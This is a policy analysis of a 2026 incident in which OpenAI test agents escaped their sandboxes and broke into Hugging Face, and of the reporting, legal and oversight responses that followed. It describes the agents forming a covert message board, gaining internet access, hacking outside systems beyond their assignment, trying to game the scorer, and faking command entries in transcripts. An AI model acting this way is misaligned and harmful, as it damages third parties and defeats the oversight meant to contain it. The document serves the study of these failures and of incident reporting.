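In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials later said that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of what the public knows about it comes from OpenAI and from outside researchers who worked on terms OpenAI had agreed to. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI.

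### The warnings before July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release.

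Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other, but on 12 May, during training, one left a note for others on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and began using the server as a message board, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several occasions when staff noticed something wrong.

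| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and unauthorized internet access | The leaders who later ran the incident response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed, and agents had gained an administrator's control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known route |
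| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigated |

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way onto the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board.

The best chance to prevent the break-in was probably on 27 June, when responders knew that agents were communicating through the server and using it to reach other machines. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. At Babcock & Wilcox in 1978, too, the people who understood the danger had failed to reach the people who could act on it. The repairs in early July resembled NORAD's after its first false alarm. The July repairs closed the route the agents had used, but agents could still use another flaw to reach the internet through the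 same server.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the message board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They also altered a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a released product. The event was both an incident with real victims and a near miss for anyone who uses Hugging Face's software.

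None of the published accounts describes an OpenAI safeguard ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. If the runs had lasted longer, only Hugging Face's defenses would have been left to stop the attack.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with the help of AI models that sort through its security data. It also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible.

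OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its own role. The alert concerned a separate attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and it had come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

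Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that day that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The matching records probably made that easier to believe than an assurance alone would have. Two American companies on good terms still needed four days after the public disclosure to make the connection, which is a discouraging precedent for an intrusion across the Pacific.

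### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

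The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Many recognized in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment.

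METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive a little differently. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many already had the answers and believed the scorer would reject them for cheating. OpenAI's account also includes this motive, and adds that its version of the scorer didn't check for cheating. The difference matters for choosing a fix, because keeping answers off the internet would help against an agent that wants to copy them, but giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible might work better against one trying to fool the scorer.

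METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples it saw were small tests. It might have missed more elaborate fakes, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and twice invited the team back after it pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models and could not run the main model itself.

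The investigation's larger limits came from the investigators' agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. They could therefore explain in detail why an agent joined the attack, but not why the staff on call on 27 June let the test continue.

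OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but investigators who can enter only by invitation will always have this worry.

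### The Medicare statistics service

Another incident besides the Hugging Face attack occurred in June, when an OpenAI model researching the cost of public health care in Australia got into closed parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed this on 24 September. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

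Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government called the event a hack. Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and questioned why the company had taken so long to tell Australia, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*.

An American reactor operator has 60 days from discovering an event to file a full written report. OpenAI may have discovered the Medicare access late, so the 84-day delay could reflect poor detection more than reluctance to disclose. Either poor detection or reluctance would be a problem for the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up that same week. Australia is an ally and the website held mostly public statistics, but a rival government that found an American agent in its health ministry would have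 decided for itself what had happened well before 84 days had passed.

### Whether any law required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later quoted the office as saying the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

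Three of SB 53's four categories clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out. The law makes an exception for tests that provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, so the exception arguably did not apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff, and that small tests of a trick did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The state's answer is defensible, but officials gave it before some of the most relevant evidence was public. METR published its evidence of faked transcripts 16 days after the hearing.

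Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because it would have required reports of some serious safeguard failures even without injury. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that the state could already have been working on such audits and on preventing losses of control. A report alone would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have given other developers an official warning.

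At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these events either.

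It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers dispute that the Act applies. OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable, so it had a stronger reason to file than the Act alone gave it. The main model was unreleased, which could be an argument against a duty to report. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was already on sale, although the version in the test had fewer safeguards.

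OpenAI apparently filed a report, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, although he writes for a training company and no official seems to have confirmed it publicly. OpenAI did not file one for a separate incident known as "RubyGems", after a public library of code. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

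The AI Office acted before the lawyers had agreed. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews article, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests cover the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations. They are the first real test of the Office's enforcement powers, which it has had only since August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questioning among its main news on 24 November.

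### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It does not rely on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

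| Subject | What the attorney general alleges | What OpenAI or METR has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI says staff saw signs in late May and on 27 June, and that some could have led to an earlier response |
| Discovery | By its own account, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face | OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face, which then helped confirm the link |
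| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's statement to the press did not address the number |
| Cooperation | OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |
| Underlying cause | A culture that put growth ahead of safety | OpenAI points to training, impossible tasks and weak safeguards; METR did not examine the company's management |

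The first allegation largely matches OpenAI's own account, except for the charge that the company acted knowingly. The allegation about culture would be much harder to prove. Some of the complaint's wording also goes further than the public evidence. It mentions foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, but if this refers to the Australian case, neither side there has found that the model accessed any patient's records.

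The dispute over how much detail OpenAI disclosed is the most important one for learning from the incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told CNBC in a statement that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

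Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI has published much more about the Hugging Face attack than any law seems to have required, but it may have told the state very little about the other incidents. A company in this position has reason to be careful, because anything it gives the attorney general may become evidence against it. SB 53 gave the state no other way to get the same facts.

The attorney general wants the court to order changes, return money to anyone who lost it and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more.

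California has asked for answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that fifteen states have jointly demanded more transparency from the company.

### Who tells the other developers

OpenAI did share some lessons through an established channel, the reporting of security flaws to software vendors. On 6 July, it told JFrog, the company that makes the package server's software, about the flaw its agents had exploited. It reported further flaws after the attack and helped JFrog test the repairs. Software companies have handled security flaws this way for decades, and a repair that JFrog releases can protect customers who have never heard of ExploitGym. But this channel works only for faults in software, and cannot fix agents that recruit one another or a company whose on-call staff do not pass on what they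 have seen.

Other developers can read the two long reports of 26 August for those lessons. The publications may already have helped, since a company that knows what to look for can search its own logs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases after OpenAI did, though that order does not prove that one led to the other. Publication also depended on OpenAI's willingness, and several existing or planned arrangements are supposed to make learning depend less on that.

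The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by a nonprofit. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group news reports by the incident they describe. An engineer can use it to find OpenAI's technical report, but the editors cannot obtain unpublished documents. They can also repeat errors from public statements. For example, the Pennsylvania announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which the company had kept for internal use.

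The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to find and group news articles from around the world, so it has much the same limitation. The OECD has also designed a common form for describing incidents, though it cannot make companies fill it in. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists the form's 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts the form. If regulators in several countries used it, they could compare reports without first translating one another's categories.

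The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is better placed to share sensitive details. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning on 27 June that agents had built a message board could have helped every member, but because members share privately, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one. Secrecy may encourage members to be frank, as it does at INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. However, the forum lacks INPO's inspections and its influence on members' insurance premiums.

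A newer approach puts outsiders inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. The company compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day Bonta sued. Mills (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that OpenAI had chosen four independent evaluators, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

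Assessors already working inside the company could have asked about the decision of 27 June within days, whereas METR arrived more than a month later and had agreed not to judge the company's response. But such assessors have less power than bank examiners, who work for a government that can order a bank to change. An AI company can also end its arrangement with assessors, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI is promising because its staff might recognize at one company a fault they had seen at the other, though this would help only if their agreements let them pass on the warning.

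The White House has also promised auditors. Under a voluntary accord signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. They have until 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before it is settled what the auditors should check. It is also unclear whether the public or other developers will see the auditors' findings.

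| Arrangement | Who can compel facts | Who can publish | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Its editors | No |
| OECD monitor and reporting framework | Nobody, unless governments write the framework into law | The OECD | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | The members, if they choose to | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Nobody; access is by agreement | METR, subject to narrow redactions | No legal duty |
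| Assessors at OpenAI | Nobody; access is by agreement | The assessors, subject to redactions and possible delays | No legal duty |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Nobody, as far as is known | Unclear | The accord is voluntary |
| EU AI Office | The Office, from providers the Act covers | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Yes, if the Office orders it |
| California's attorney general | The attorney general, by subpoena | The attorney general, mainly through court filings | Only if a court orders it or OpenAI settles |

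Only enforcers can compel companies to disclose facts, and companies will tell them as little as their lawyers advise. Bodies that mainly want to spread lessons must rely on goodwill. American aviation avoids much of this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records after a crash, and it publishes its findings. Plaintiffs cannot use its reports as evidence in a damages suit, so airlines have less reason to resist. The Transportation Department must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, though it may reject them.

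METR has asked companies for part of such a system. According to The Decoder, it wants them to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst cases for root causes, preferably with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A company could start doing this now, but an independent board would need a statute. AI companies would object, with some reason, that the board's investigators would see their most valuable secrets, though aircraft manufacturers have had to accept a similar risk.

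### What 80 incidents can show

If the attorney general has accurately described OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents, the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, and an explanation that fits only that attack is incomplete. Eighty is also a minimum, since OpenAI can admit only to incidents it has noticed.

It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's agents are. The July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents, and the complaint's opening summary does not give the total number the company ran. It also isn't obvious what counts as one incident. Somebody had to decide whether to count the Hugging Face attack as one loss of control or 700.

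Trends are just as easy to misread. Suppose a company runs a million agents in one year, 200 of them escape, and its monitors catch 10% of the escapes. It records 20 incidents. The next year it runs two million agents, 200 escape again, and better monitors catch 40%, so it records 80. The count has quadrupled because the company is four times as likely to notice an escape, even though each agent is half as likely to escape. A regulator that penalized the company for the higher count would discourage companies from looking for escapes. For the same reason, OpenAI's 80 incidents don't show that its models are worse than those of a rival that has disclosed three.

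The count would be far more useful with a few more facts about each incident, most importantly how long the agent was loose before anyone noticed, who noticed, and which safeguards were left. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed first, OpenAI took about nine days to trace the intrusion to its agents, and OpenAI's safeguards had failed. In a simple total, this incident would count the same as one that a monitor stopped within a minute with two other barriers intact, although nuclear regulators would put the two in quite different classes.

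Investigators could also estimate how many incidents went undetected, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company's monitors find 60 escapes in a year, outside organizations separately report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the 20 that outsiders reported, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all escapes, there were about 100, including 32 on neither list. The estimate assumes the two lists are independent, which they seldom are. Both groups tend to notice the most conspicuous agents, so the true total would probably be higher.
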